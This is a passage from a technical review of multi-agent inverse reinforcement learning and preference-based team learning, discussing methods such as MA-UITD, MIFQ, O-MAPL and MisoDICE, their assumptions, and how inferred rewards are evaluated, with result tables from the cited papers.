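The definition allows any belief, but the temporal-difference loss uses the partners' recorded actions. MA-UITD therefore assumes that each agent correctly expects how the others behave, which, combined with the softmax rule, makes the model a QRE. In the earlier example, it would lead to the same error as the analyst's, inferring that the cautious hunter dislikes sharing a stag when he actually distrusts his partner. Zhang and colleagues leave inferring beliefs and rewards jointly for future work.

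If an analyst believes an agent expected its partners to act differently than they did in the data, the analyst could reweight the recorded transitions to match that expectation. For example, if a hunter's partner chose stag in 90% of rounds but the hunter expected 10%, the rounds with a stag-hunting partner would get a weight of $0.1/0.9\approx0.11$ and the others $0.9/0.1=9$. This only works if the data contain every action the agent expected its partners to take.

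The agents must also choose independently of one another in each state. The loss for an action averages over what the partners did in the rounds when the agent took that action, but if the agents choose simultaneously, an agent's belief about its partners should average over all rounds. In the record with 90 shared hares and 10 shared stags, hunter 1's partner hunted stag every time that hunter 1 did. MA-UITD would therefore estimate the value of stag as if choosing it guaranteed the partner's help. Because hunter 1 still chose stag only 10% of the time, the inferred reward for a shared hare would exceed that for a shared stag by about 2.2, as in the turn-taking model of Yu and colleagues.

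Zhang and colleagues' data for *Gems* has a similar structure, since half comes from fully cooperative experts and half from fully competitive ones. Until the type of episode is clear from the players' positions, a player that heads for the purple gem usually has a partner doing the same. If the data includes a label for the pair or the type of episode, adding it to the state separates the two groups, so the beliefs can differ between them.

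## Teams that share one reward

MA-AIRL, MAMQL and MA-UITD infer a separate reward function for each agent. In a cooperative game, one function is enough because all the agents have the same goal. The remaining problem is credit assignment, or working out how much each agent contributed to the shared reward.

Suppose that an analyst writes the team reward as the sum of two agents' shares. For any constant $c$,

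$$r(s,a)=r_1(s,a)+r_2(s,a)=\big[r_1(s,a)+c\big]+\big[r_2(s,a)-c\big].$$

If two cooks together earn 10 for delivering a soup, their shares could be 5 and 5, 13 and −3, or $5 + c$ and $5 - c$ for any other $c$. Each cook acts to increase the total, so both behave the same way under every split, even if $c$ differs between states and joint actions. The team's behaviour therefore provides no evidence about individual shares.

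Requiring each agent's share to depend only on the state and that agent's own action removes most of this freedom. Neither share can then vary with the other agent's action, so any amount moved from one share to the other can depend only on the state. But shares of this form add up to a separable reward, which can't represent the stag hunt.

An analyst could instead calculate how much the team reward would fall if one cook stood still. This drop is the same however the team reward is split among the cooks, but calculating it requires the team reward for a joint action that may not appear in the data.

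### Local values and mixing networks

Splitting values between agents is still useful for computation. For the team of five with 7,776 joint actions in every state, local Q-functions need only 30 values. Value factorisation builds the team's Q-function from such local ones. The simplest version, the value-decomposition network (VDN), adds them up:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(s,a)=\sum_i Q_i(o_i,a_i),$$

where $o_i$ is what agent $i$ can observe. Since $\exp(Q_1+Q_2)=\exp(Q_1)\exp(Q_2)$, a softmax policy for the whole team then splits into independent softmax policies for its members.

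A mixing network is a small neural network that combines the local values in place of the sum. A second network, the hypernetwork, generates the mixing network's weights from the full state of the game, so an agent's value can count for more in some situations than in others. QMIX, a widely used method for ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning, keeps these weights non-negative, so raising a local value never lowers the total. Each agent can then find its part of the best joint action by maximising its own local Q-function. The mixing network needs the full state only during training, and afterwards each agent acts on its own observations.

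Non-negative weights rule out some games, including the stag hunt. Suppose hunter 1's local value is higher for stag than for hare. The total must then be at least as high for stag as for hare, whatever hunter 2 does. But when hunter 2 hunts hare, the true payoffs are 0 for stag and 1 for hare. If hunter 1's local value is instead higher for hare, the same problem occurs when hunter 2 hunts stag. The problem disappears if each hunter can see which way the other is heading, because his local values can then differ between the two cases.

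### MIFQ

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2024), in *Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning*, combined mixing networks with *IQ-Learn*, which calculates both policy and reward from one Q-function. Their method, MIFQ, dates from 2023. Each agent has a local Q-function, and from it follow a local soft value and a local reward:

$$V_i(o_i)=\log\sum_{a_i}\exp Q_i(o_i,a_i), \qquad r_i(o_i,a_i)=Q_i(o_i,a_i)-\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V_i(o_i')\big].$$

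One mixing network, $M_V$, combines the local values, and another, $M_R$, combines the local rewards with their signs reversed. The loss is

$$\min_Q\ \ \mathbb E_{\text{rec}}\big[M_R(-r_1,\dots,-r_n)\big]+(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E_{s_0}\big[M_V(V_1,\dots,V_n)\big].$$

The two terms have the same roles as in *IQ-Learn*.

Bui and colleagues wanted to keep the loss convex, so that every local minimum is also a global minimum. The soft value $V_i$ is convex in the Q-values, and so is $-r_i$, which is a linear term plus a multiple of an average of soft values. Mixing these terms preserves convexity if both mixing networks are convex and non-decreasing in each input, so the loss is then convex in the local Q-values. A two-layer network meets this condition if its weights are non-negative and its activation function is convex and non-decreasing. MIFQ meets it by taking the absolute values of the weights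 and using the ELU activation function.

This guarantee applies only while the mixing weights are fixed, but the 2023 version of MIFQ trains them on the same loss, with a squared penalty on the total reward. The mixing networks can then lower the loss by setting their weights to zero and adjusting only their biases, the constants they add to their outputs. The local Q-functions would then have no effect on the loss, so they would learn nothing. MIFQ's results suggest that training avoids this outcome in practice, but convexity doesn't explain why.

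The local rewards also don't measure the agents' contributions. Adding a constant to one agent's rewards requires no matching change to another's, because the biases in the mixing networks can cancel it. Bui and colleagues prove that MIFQ is equivalent to running *IQ-Learn* on each agent separately if both networks are the same weighted sum and the agents' Q-functions share no parameters.

They tested the method in three sets of games. SMACv2 is a set of battles from the video game *StarCraft II*, in which each agent controls one unit with a limited view and the team fights the game's built-in opponent. Team composition and starting positions vary from battle to battle. In *Gold Miner*, two agents compete with two hand-programmed opponents to collect gold. The third set consists of cooperative particle games, among them a three-agent version of *Simple Spread* and a game in which one agent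 can only speak and the other can only move. The recordings came from trained teams, with 4,096 trajectories for each SMACv2 and *Gold Miner* task and 128 for each particle game. The SMACv2 figures below are averages over six tasks, and those for *Gold Miner* are averages over three:

| | SMACv2 (wins) | *Gold Miner* (wins) | *Simple Spread* (return) | Speaker and listener (return) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
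| Experts | 82% | 76% | −10.7 | −19.7 |
| MIFQ | 56% | 35% | −23.3 | −31.3 |
| *IQ-Learn*, local values added | 29% | 13% | −24.1 | −46.6 |
| MAGAIL | 23% | 26% | −30.3 | −136.5 |
| *IQ-Learn*, separate agents | 18.5% | 10% | −24.4 | −47.3 |
| Behavioural cloning | 10% | 21% | −23.6 | −28.6 |

Using mixing networks instead of simple addition nearly doubled the win rate in SMACv2. In the particle games, which have deterministic transitions, behavioral cloning did about as well as MIFQ or slightly better. MIFQ's average win rate fell to 12% when it had 128 trajectories per SMACv2 task instead of 4,096.

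In every training round, MIFQ ran the current policies in new episodes and estimated the starting value from the resulting transitions. An analyst could use recorded transitions instead, as with MAMQL, but Bui and colleagues did not train MIFQ that way. The scores also measure only the policies, which come directly from the local Q-functions, so the scores are not evidence that the rewards are accurate.

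### Comparisons in place of rewards

Someone who can't put a number on a team's performance may still be able to watch two recordings and pick the better one. The usual model of such judgements is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two trajectories $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the probability that the judge prefers $\sigma_1$ is

$$P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\frac{\exp\big(\sum_{\sigma_1}r(s,a)\big)}{\exp\big(\sum_{\sigma_1}r(s,a)\big)+\exp\big(\sum_{\sigma_2}r(s,a)\big)}.$$

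This is the softmax rule applied to a choice between two recordings. If one has a total reward of 5 and the other 4, the judge prefers the first 73% of the time.

Comparisons can distinguish between rewards that explain behaviour equally well, such as the true and shaped rewards for the animal that walks from its nest through a tunnel to food. Under the true reward, a recording of the whole walk totals 1, and a recording in which the animal stops and stays in the tunnel totals 0. Under the shaped reward, the totals are 0.9 and 0.8. A judge who follows the true reward prefers the full walk 73% of the time, while one who follows the shaped reward prefers it only 52% of the time.

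However, a reward inferred from comparisons reflects the preferences of whoever judged them. If a researcher compares recordings of two mice by how well they cooperate, the inferred reward will capture the researcher's idea of cooperation, whatever the mice were trying to do. Comparisons are therefore better suited to training a good team than to explaining a recorded team's behaviour.

They also don't solve the credit problem, because each judgement depends only on the totals. Moving reward from one agent to another doesn't change any judgement, nor does moving it between two steps if every recording contains both or neither. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that existing offline methods do little to divide credit over time, even for a single agent.

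### From comparisons to a team policy

The standard route has two stages. A reward network is fitted to make the recorded judgements as likely as possible, and then offline reinforcement learning trains a team on its output. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, object that this takes many comparisons and that a policy trained on a flawed reward inherits its flaws. Their method learns a Q-function directly. Since each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward, they replace $r(s,a)$ in the Bradley-Terry formula with

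$$Q_{\text{tot}}(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V_{\text{tot}}(s')\big]$$

and adjust $Q_{\text{tot}}$ until it explains the judgements. A squared penalty again keeps the implied rewards from growing without limit.

The soft value needs extra care offline. O-MAPL defines it relative to $\mu$, the policy that produced the data:

$$V_{\text{tot}}(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\mu(a\mid s)\exp\big(Q_{\text{tot}}(s,a)/\beta\big),$$

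where $\beta$ is the reciprocal of the rationality parameter. Joint actions that the recorded team never took have a weight of zero here, which is a form of pessimism. To avoid summing over thousands of joint actions, the algorithm minimises the average of $e^x-x-1$ over the recorded data, with $x=(Q_{\text{tot}}-V_{\text{tot}})/\beta$. At the minimum, the average of $e^x$ in each state is 1, and rearranging this gives the formula above.

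$Q_{\text{tot}}$ and $V_{\text{tot}}$ are weighted sums of local functions plus a bias. MIFQ could use a two-layer mixing network because its loss only pushes recorded rewards up. Training on a comparison raises one trajectory's reward and lowers the other's, and only a linear mixture keeps the problem well behaved in both directions. In practice, the hypernetwork also receives the joint action, so the bias can represent interactions such as those in the stag hunt. The local functions then need not account for those interactions, which is another reason not to interpret them as the agents' contributions.

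Finally, each agent learns its policy by weighted behavioural cloning, which weights each recorded action by $\exp\big((Q_{\text{tot}}-V_{\text{tot}})/\beta\big)$. Bui and colleagues prove that training the agents separately in this way optimises the whole team's weighted objective as well as independent policies can. Independent policies may still coordinate badly. Suppose $Q_{\text{tot}}$ equals the stag hunt's payoff table, $\beta=1$ and all four joint actions are equally common in the data. Under the ideal joint policy, the hunters choose differently in 8% of rounds. Under the extracted policies, each hunter independently chooses stag 85% of the time, so they choose differently in about 25% of rounds.

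There were no human judgements of multi-agent recordings to train on, so Bui and colleagues produced their own in two ways. One was a rule that prefers any trajectory from a stronger team's dataset to any from a weaker team's. The other was to have the language model GPT-4o compare descriptions of the two games, including the units' health and positions. They used 2,000 pairs per task for *StarCraft* and 1,000 for MAMuJoCo, in which several agents control different joints of one simulated robot. GPT-4o could not judge the robot tasks because their states don't translate into meaningful descriptions. The table gives average win rates over the 15 SMACv2 tasks and returns for the three robots:

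| | SMACv2, rule | SMACv2, GPT-4o | Hopper | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O-MAPL | 32% | 35% | 1,114 | 1,406 | 4,382 |
| Same, local values added | 29% | 32% | 847 | 1,376 | 4,288 |
| Two stages | 22% | 28% | 890 | 1,334 | 4,234 |
| Cloning the preferred trajectories | 22% | 26% | 808 | 1,304 | 4,120 |
| Separate agents | 18% | 23% | 782 | 1,312 | 4,029 |

Most of the improvement over separate learning came from having a team value, and the learned mixing weights added only three percentage points in SMACv2. The advantage on Ant is well within the reported spread of about 160. With the rule's labels, fitting a reward first was no better on average than cloning the preferred trajectories. In *corridor*, an older *StarCraft* task, fitting a reward first won only 49% of games, compared with 89% for cloning.

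Every method did better on average in SMACv2 with GPT-4o's labels than with the rule's. One likely reason is that GPT-4o judged the games themselves, whereas the rule prefers the stronger team's trajectory even when that team played badly. Neither source tests how well the method works with labels from people, who may disagree with each other or contradict themselves.

### Which comparisons a game needs

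Outside cooperative games, the agents may disagree about which recording is better, so the data must contain a separate judgement for each agent. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which recordings are needed to find a Nash equilibrium from such data. Their counterexample consists of two zero-sum games. The numbers are payoffs to the player who chooses the row, and the other player loses the same amount:

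| | Game A: left | Game A: right | Game B: left | Game B: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The equilibrium is top-left in game A and bottom-right in game B. Suppose the dataset contains only these two outcomes. Both are worth 0.5 in both games, so each player is equally likely to prefer either one, and no number of comparisons can distinguish the games. If an algorithm's players choose top with probability $p$ and left with probability $q$, their possible gains from deviating add up to $1-(p+q)/2$ in game A and $(p+q)/2$ in game B. These sums total 1, so the players' combined gain from deviating must be at least 0.5 in one of the games. Recording the payoffs themselves would not help, since they are also 0.5 for both outcomes in both games.

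A single agent needs data only on the best policy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues prove that in a game, it is enough for the data to cover an equilibrium and its unilateral deviations, the cases where one agent departs from the equilibrium and the others keep to it. In game A, the deviations add top-right and bottom-left, whose payoffs distinguish game A from game B. In a one-shot game with five agents and six actions each, a deterministic equilibrium and its unilateral deviations make up only 26 of the 7,776 joint actions.

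This condition is hard to check. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) points out that it is circular, because deciding whether the data cover the deviations from an equilibrium requires knowing the equilibrium. Learning from comparisons also requires pairs of recordings that differ in ways that provide evidence about rewards. If the agents do exactly the same things in both recordings, the reward totals cancel and the pair provides evidence only about transitions.

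The algorithm in the proof keeps a range of rewards that fit the judgements. For each joint policy it compares the most a deviating agent could plausibly earn with the least it could plausibly earn by complying, and it returns the policy with the smallest difference. This is too slow to run on realistic games. For their experiments, Zhang, Wang and colleagues fitted a reward network to the comparisons and trained a team on it offline with VDN. They simulated the judges by applying the Bradley-Terry model to the true returns. The datasets were equally large but differed in who had played:

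| Recorded teams | *Reference* | *Overcooked* |
|---|---|---|
| Experts only | −29.0 | 3.4 |
| Experts and random players, 3:1 | −18.8 | 35.3 |
| Experts, experts with one weaker player, and random players, 2:1:1 | −18.8 | 221.8 |
| The same three and all-weaker teams, in equal parts | −18.9 | 238.9 |

A reward network trained only on expert recordings learns almost nothing, because the recordings it compares are too similar. In *Reference*, a game in which each of two agents knows only the other's target, adding recordings of random play was enough to fix this. In *Overcooked*, results improved greatly only with recordings in which only one player performed poorly, as the theory would suggest. The choice of dataset made no difference in *Simple Spread*, however, and in a chasing game that requires precise movement, a higher proportion of expert play mattered more than variety.

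These returns are not due to the inferred reward alone. Training also included a bonus of $\beta\log\pi_b$, where $\pi_b$ is a policy cloned from the recorded behaviour, to keep the team close to the data. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to O-MAPL's.) With the most varied *Overcooked* dataset, the return was 0 without the bonus, 150 with $\beta=1$ and 240 with $\beta=100$. Retraining with shuffled rewards would show how much of the 240 is due to the inferred reward.

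The comparisons can't distinguish a reward of 0.1 at each of 50 steps from a reward of 5 at the last one, and the fitted networks tended to produce isolated spikes that are hard to learn from. The networks could also reward habits that identify experts but don't affect the score, such as a particular opening move. Zhang, Wang and colleagues added a penalty on changes in reward between neighbouring steps, which raised the return in *Reference* from −21.9 to about −18.9 but didn't help in *Overcooked*. A smooth reward is easier to train on, but it isn't necessarily closer to the true one, because many games give rewards only at certain moments.

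All this assumes honest judgements. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) allows an attacker to alter a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data in any way. If the data cover every direction in feature space, the bound on the method's Nash gap grows almost in proportion to $\epsilon$. If the data cover only an equilibrium and its unilateral deviations, the bound grows with $\sqrt\epsilon$. Cutting the corrupted share from 4% to 1% then halves the part of the bound due to corruption, whereas with full coverage it would reduce that part to about a quarter. Both bounds also grow with the number of agents.

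Neither procedure is practical to compute. Nika and colleagues give a faster procedure for coarse correlated equilibria, in which no agent gains by deciding in advance to ignore the shared signal. The faster procedure keeps the $\sqrt\epsilon$ rate. The result also matters for labels from a language model, because the model's mistakes may not be random.

### Teams of mixed skill

MIFQ learns from expert play, but an archive of team games may also contain many poor ones that aren't labeled as such. A policy trained to imitate the whole archive copies the mistakes. An IRL method that assumes competent play may infer a preference from a common mistake.

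*MisoDICE* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) first uses comparisons to find good trajectories. GPT-4o judges randomly chosen pairs, and O-MAPL fits a Q-function to the judgements. The method then calculates a reward for every recorded step, sums the rewards in each trajectory and treats the $k$ trajectories with the highest totals as expert play. This step tolerates large errors in the inferred rewards because it uses them only to rank trajectories.

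The next step trains a team to visit the states and joint actions that are typical of the selected games. Let $\rho^E(s,a)$ be their frequency in the selected games and $\rho^U(s,a)$ their frequency in the whole archive. A discriminator estimates the ratio of the two, and the training reward is

$$r(s,a)=\log\frac{\rho^E(s,a)}{\rho^U(s,a)}.$$

MA-AIRL's discriminator needed rollouts to compare with the recorded data. This method works offline because both sides of its comparison are recorded. The resulting reward measures how typical an action is of good teams, but it does not identify their goal. If the selected games make up a sixth of the archive and all games are equally long, no action's reward can exceed $\log 6\approx1.8$, however much the action contributes to winning.

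For each task, Bui and colleagues mixed 200 expert trajectories with 1,000 poor ones. MisoDICE's average return over the 15 SMACv2 tasks was 9.8. Behavior cloning averaged 7.3 on the whole dataset and 7.6 on only the selected trajectories, so selection alone helped little. O-MAPL's own policies averaged 7.2, while a two-stage method that fitted a reward to the same kind of comparisons averaged 8.9. O-MAPL did better than the two-stage method in the O-MAPL experiments, which suggests that the better way to learn a policy from comparisons depends on the data.

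Results were generally best with $k$ around 200, the true number of expert games, which an analyst with a real archive would not know. Other values did not do much worse. In MAMuJoCo, where GPT-4o can't judge the recordings, the comparisons came from a rule that had access to the right answers.

Ranking whole games also discards good play by individuals. If a skilled player is on a weak team, the game ranks low and the player's actions are treated as poor examples. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (2026) argues that judging entire team trajectories becomes impractical as teams grow, and that comparing agents with one another makes little sense when their roles differ. Its method, MAGPIE, uses judgements about individual agents instead. If a judge compares the same agent's behaviour in two equally long recordings, the Bradley-Terry model can recover that agent's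 share of the reward up to a constant. This relies on the judge to decide which agent deserves the credit.

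## Testing inferred rewards where the true reward is known

Experimenters who build a simulated game also write its reward functions. They can train experts on those rewards, give an inference method only the experts' states and actions, and compare the inferred rewards with the ones they wrote. The true rewards of mice or drivers are unknown, so most of the evidence on how well the methods work comes from simulations. Some tests score the policies that a method produces and others score its rewards, and a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

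### Scoring the policies

In the most common test, experimenters run the learned agents in new episodes and add up their true rewards. A high return shows that the agents play well, but agents can play well without an inferred reward. In Fu and colleagues' *Keep-Away* experiment, the player heading for the landmark averaged −3.84 in the original pair and −3.87 in a pair trained by behavioural cloning, which infers no reward. The return is evidence about an inferred reward only if the experimenters trained the policy on that reward. MAMQL and MA-UITD instead take their policies directly from learned values.

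In a competitive game, the return also depends on the opponent. Yu and colleagues use cross-play, in which one learned player plays against one expert. This shows which learned player is weak, but not how the learned players would do against each other.

The Nash gap measures how far a set of policies is from equilibrium. Freihaut and Ramponi define it for learned policies $\hat\pi$ as

$$\mathcal E(\hat\pi)=\max_i\ \max_{\pi_i}\ \Big[V_i^{(\pi_i,\hat\pi_{-i})}-V_i^{(\hat\pi_i,\hat\pi_{-i})}\Big],$$

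with values computed from the true rewards. They prefer it to a comparison of returns because two equilibria of the same game can have different values. In the stag hunt, two learned hunters who always choose hare have a Nash gap of zero, although each earns 1 where the recorded stag hunters earned 3. They play the game without a mistake, but they are poor imitations.

To compute the gap, experimenters have to train each player's best response to the learned policies. A weak optimiser misses some profitable deviations and so underestimates the gap, as Fu and colleagues warn about their own figures. In *Keep-Away*, they estimated a gap of 0.011 for the experts, 0.032 for the clones and 0.067 for policies trained on their inferred rewards. The Nash gap also scores policies, so it can be zero even when the inferred rewards are wrong. In the game of Chicken, their inferred rewards led to a gap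 of exactly zero, although the conflict between the drivers had disappeared from the payoffs.

### Scoring the rewards

The direct approach is to correlate the true and inferred rewards for the same transitions. Pearson's coefficient measures how close the relation is to a straight line. Harmless changes, such as doubling every reward or adding a constant, do not affect it. Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's coefficient applied to ranks, so it measures only whether the inferred rewards are in the right order.

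An inferred reward can correlate highly with the true reward and still favour the wrong action. Suppose an inferred payoff table for the stag hunt gives 1.1 for a shared stag instead of 3 and is otherwise correct. Over the four outcomes, the rank correlation is 1 and the Pearson correlation is 0.85. But if a hunter's partner chooses stag 40% of the time, stag has the higher expected payoff under the true table (1.2 against 0.6), while hare has the higher expected payoff under the inferred one (0.6 against 0.44).

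Correlations also cover only the transitions in the test set. If the recorded hunters always chose the same animal as each other, an inferred reward function could give a lone hare hunter a reward of 5 and still have a correlation of 1 with the true reward. Hunting stag together would then no longer be an equilibrium under the inferred function.

The opposite error is also possible, because correlation penalises harmless shaping. Take the animal that walks from its nest through a tunnel to food:

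| Step | True reward | Shaped reward | Advantage under either reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nest to tunnel | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Tunnel to food | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Staying in the tunnel | 0 | −0.1 | −0.10 |
| Turning back | 0 | −1 | −0.19 |

On a recording of complete walks, the two rewards have a correlation of −1, the worst possible score, although both lead to the same behaviour. Fu and colleagues say they measured the Nash gap in *Keep-Away* instead of comparing rewards because of this difficulty.

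Comparing the advantages in the last column seems fairer, because shaping shifts the value of an action and the value of its state by the same amount and so cancels out of the advantage. In 2021, Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC that removes shaping without needing the game's dynamics. It averages each reward over a fixed mix of states and actions, uses those averages to cancel any shaping potential, and computes the distance from the Pearson correlation between the resulting rewards.

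A distance between reward functions such as EPIC requires rewards for steps that nobody took, which a simulator can supply. It may also be too strict for games. In a one-shot stag hunt, a bonus that a hunter gets whenever his partner hunts stag doesn't affect his own choices, but EPIC would count it as a difference because it isn't shaping.

A test that takes less work checks whether the inferred reward separates good trajectories from bad ones. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026), a single-agent paper, uses it for two robot-control tasks. Shaping does not change the order of the trajectories if they start in the same state and the experimenters compare discounted returns over whole episodes. But the test is easy to pass when the bad trajectories are very bad.

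### Retraining

Experimenters can also train new policies on the inferred reward and score them with the true one. In the original game, this test is poor at distinguishing among the better inference methods. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) applies it to a *StarCraft* battle with two allied agents, one of which knows the true reward while the other learns it. At each stage of learning, the experimenters trained both agents on the current reward estimates and counted their wins in 100 trials. Three of the four inference methods ended up with the same win rate as the true reward, so the win rate can't show which of the three inferred the best reward.

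Changing the game makes the test harder. In Fu and colleagues' auction, the bidder with an inferred neural-network reward earned 87% of the equilibrium payoff against the original rivals, while the copied policy earned 81%. It lost this lead against new rivals, though both differences are small compared with the spread between training runs.

Fu and colleagues propose a general standard called player-agnostic rationality. However the other players behave, an agent's best achievable return under the inferred reward must be within $\varepsilon$ of its best achievable return under the true reward. Checking every possible behaviour is impractical, but testing with even a few new partners covers more than self-play does. Villin and Dimitrakakis ran such a test by replacing one of their chefs with an artificial partner.

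### Three methods on three games

Zhang and colleagues compared MA-UITD with MAMQL and MA-AIRL on the cooperative *Simple Spread*, the competitive *Simple Push* and the general-sum *Gems*. Each dataset held between 500 and 4,000 expert episodes. They trained every method three times with different random seeds and let each set of policies play 500 episodes. For *Simple Push*, they used cross-play. The table gives mean returns, with the standard deviation across seeds:

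| | *Simple Spread* | *Simple Push*, adversary | *Simple Push*, other player | *Gems* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | −21.592 | 0.722 | −7.228 | 3.581 |
| MA-UITD | −21.848 ± 0.033 | 0.586 ± 0.021 | −7.319 ± 0.022 | 2.953 ± 0.099 |
| MAMQL | −28.098 ± 0.415 | 0.468 ± 0.003 | −7.443 ± 0.008 | 2.587 ± 0.542 |
| MA-AIRL | −22.135 ± 0.071 | −0.041 ± 0.005 | −7.885 ± 0.081 | 0.516 ± 0.004 |

They then correlated the inferred rewards with the true ones on 500 expert episodes that they had kept out of training. Each cell gives Pearson's coefficient and then Spearman's:

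| | *Simple Spread* | *Simple Push*, adversary | *Simple Push*, other player | *Gems* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA-UITD | 0.940, 0.942 | 0.564, 0.372 | 0.854, 0.554 | 0.711, 0.321 |
| MAMQL | −0.140, −0.154 | 0.081, 0.000 | −0.003, −0.074 | 0.142, 0.174 |
| MA-AIRL | 0.641, 0.745 | 0.178, 0.145 | 0.581, 0.375 | 0.230, 0.145 |

The standard deviations across seeds are at most 0.07, except for MA-UITD's adversary, where they are 0.184 and 0.138.

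MA-UITD ranks first in every column of both tables. Its reward maps for *Simple Spread* also make sense. When one agent is close to a landmark, the other landmark becomes more rewarding for its partner, and the two agents' maps are nearly identical, as expected in a cooperative game. MA-AIRL's maps have narrow peaks around single landmarks. MAMQL's maps show high rewards in the wrong regions and differ markedly between the two agents.

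Part of MA-UITD's lead in the second table may come from its assumption that rewards depend only on the state reached, as the true rewards do in these games. The other two methods received the same information about states and actions but do not make this assumption. The assumption leaves less room for shaping, which lowers the correlation with the true rewards.

### Where the scores disagree

In *Simple Push*, MAMQL ranks above MA-AIRL on returns but below it on how well the inferred rewards correlate with the true ones. MAMQL's adversary and its opponent fall short of the expert's return by 0.25 and 0.22, while MA-AIRL's players fall short by 0.76 and 0.66. However, MAMQL's rewards are essentially uncorrelated with the true ones, while MA-AIRL's are positively correlated for both players.

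The zero correlation between MAMQL's rewards and the true ones has two possible explanations. MAMQL's rewards may be heavily shaped versions of the true rewards, and so equally good for training players in the original game. Or its learned values may predict the experts' actions well while the rewards computed from them are mostly noise, because MAMQL estimates the next state's value from a single recorded transition. Retraining players on the rewards would distinguish the two, since only shaped rewards would produce good players. Zhang and colleagues report neither retraining nor a distance that ignores shaping, so the zero correlation does not prove that MAMQL's rewards are useless.

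*Gems* has a similar disagreement. MA-AIRL's players never collected a purple gem together, so they missed the cooperative half of the data, but its Pearson correlation is higher than MAMQL's. Purple gems were 50.9% of the gems MAMQL's players collected, close to the 50% that Zhang and colleagues give for the experts, and 44.8% of those MA-UITD's players collected. By this measure, MAMQL imitates the experts better than MA-UITD, although its return is lower. This is likely because some of its episodes ended with no gem, which lowers the return but doesn't affect the percentages.

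The rank correlations in *Gems* also look worse than they are. The held-out recordings contain 10,274 steps in 500 episodes, and only the last step of an episode can bring a reward. If half the episodes end with a purple gem and the rest with a private gem for one player or the other, each player gets a reward on about 3.6% of steps. An inferred reward could place all these steps above all the others and still give slightly different values to steps that are truly worth zero. When a share $q$ of the steps brings a reward, the rank correlation is then about

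$$\sqrt{3q(1-q)}\approx0.32.$$

MA-UITD's score of 0.321 is therefore about as high as we can expect from this kind of model. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about the continuous-action games, where small errors reverse the order of transitions with nearly equal rewards.

### A return above the experts'

Only MA-UITD was run on versions of the games with continuous actions, since MAMQL needs a finite list of actions and Zhang and colleagues give no MA-AIRL scores for them. The correlations for *Gems* are for the red and the blue player:

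| | *Simple Spread* | *Simple Push*, adversary | *Simple Push*, other player | *Gems* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return, experts | −33.338 | −0.063 | −6.707 | 3.337 |
| Return, MA-UITD | −36.783 ± 0.100 | −2.286 ± 0.179 | −8.611 ± 0.396 | 3.983 ± 0.026 |
| Pearson | 0.828 ± 0.033 | 0.339 ± 0.022 | 0.717 ± 0.219 | 0.663 ± 0.129, 0.643 ± 0.139 |
| Spearman | 0.388 ± 0.089 | 0.322 ± 0.093 | 0.396 ± 0.035 | 0.294 ± 0.028, 0.305 ± 0.010 |

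Zhang and colleagues describe the *Gems* return as matching the experts'. In fact it is 19% higher, which means that the learned players behave differently from the recorded ones. The payoffs show how. Assume that every episode ends when the players collect a purple gem, which gives each of them 6, or when one player collects a private gem, which gives that player 1 and the other nothing. The average return per player is then 6 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. If a share $p$ of episodes ends with a purple gem, the average return is

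$$6p+0.5(1-p)=0.5+5.5p.$$

The learned players' return of 3.983 implies that $p$ is 63%, and the experts' 3.337 implies 52%. If some episodes end without any gem, both shares are a little higher, at most 66% and 56%. Either way, the learned players cooperate more often than the experts.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference of 0.65. The standard deviation of 0.026 across the three sets of policies understates the variation due to chance, because all three started from the same positions and used the same random draws. With 500 independent episodes, chance alone would give each average a standard deviation of about 0.12. If the experts' figure also comes from 500 episodes, the difference is still nearly four times its standard error.

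The formula fits the discrete game less well. It reproduces the purple-gem shares of MA-UITD and MA-AIRL, but it gives 56% for the experts, while Zhang and colleagues list 50%. The 50% may be the proportion they used to mix the dataset rather than a result from the test episodes.

A higher return is better for building a strong team, but it is an error when inferring what the recorded players wanted. Ranking methods by return would favor methods that make this error. For example, a pair that always went for the purple gem would earn 6, far more than any method in the comparison, but would misrepresent half the recordings.

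The experts' average return is an odd target because it combines a cooperative half that earns about 6 with a competitive half that earns about 0.5. No single equilibrium produced this dataset, though each half may be an equilibrium of its own, since *Gems* resembles the stag hunt. A player gains nothing by waiting at a purple gem while its partner races for a private one. But all three methods fit one policy per player to the whole mixture. A learned pair can match the average return without resembling either group, for example if its players often switch strategies halfway through an episode.

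*Simple Push* has the opposite combination of scores. For the player heading for the landmark, the inferred reward has a Pearson correlation of 0.717 with the true reward, but the player's return is 1.9 below the expert's, compared with a gap of 0.09 in the discrete game. The contrastive loss flaw described earlier affects both the policy and the reward here. The experts in the continuous games were also trained differently, so comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

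### Limits of the comparison and tests by others

The comparison has no scores for random play or behavioural cloning. A random-play score would help readers judge whether a shortfall of 0.25 in *Simple Push* is large. A cloning baseline is needed to tell whether inferring a reward improved the policies at all, especially since MA-UITD's behavioural loss is a form of cloning.

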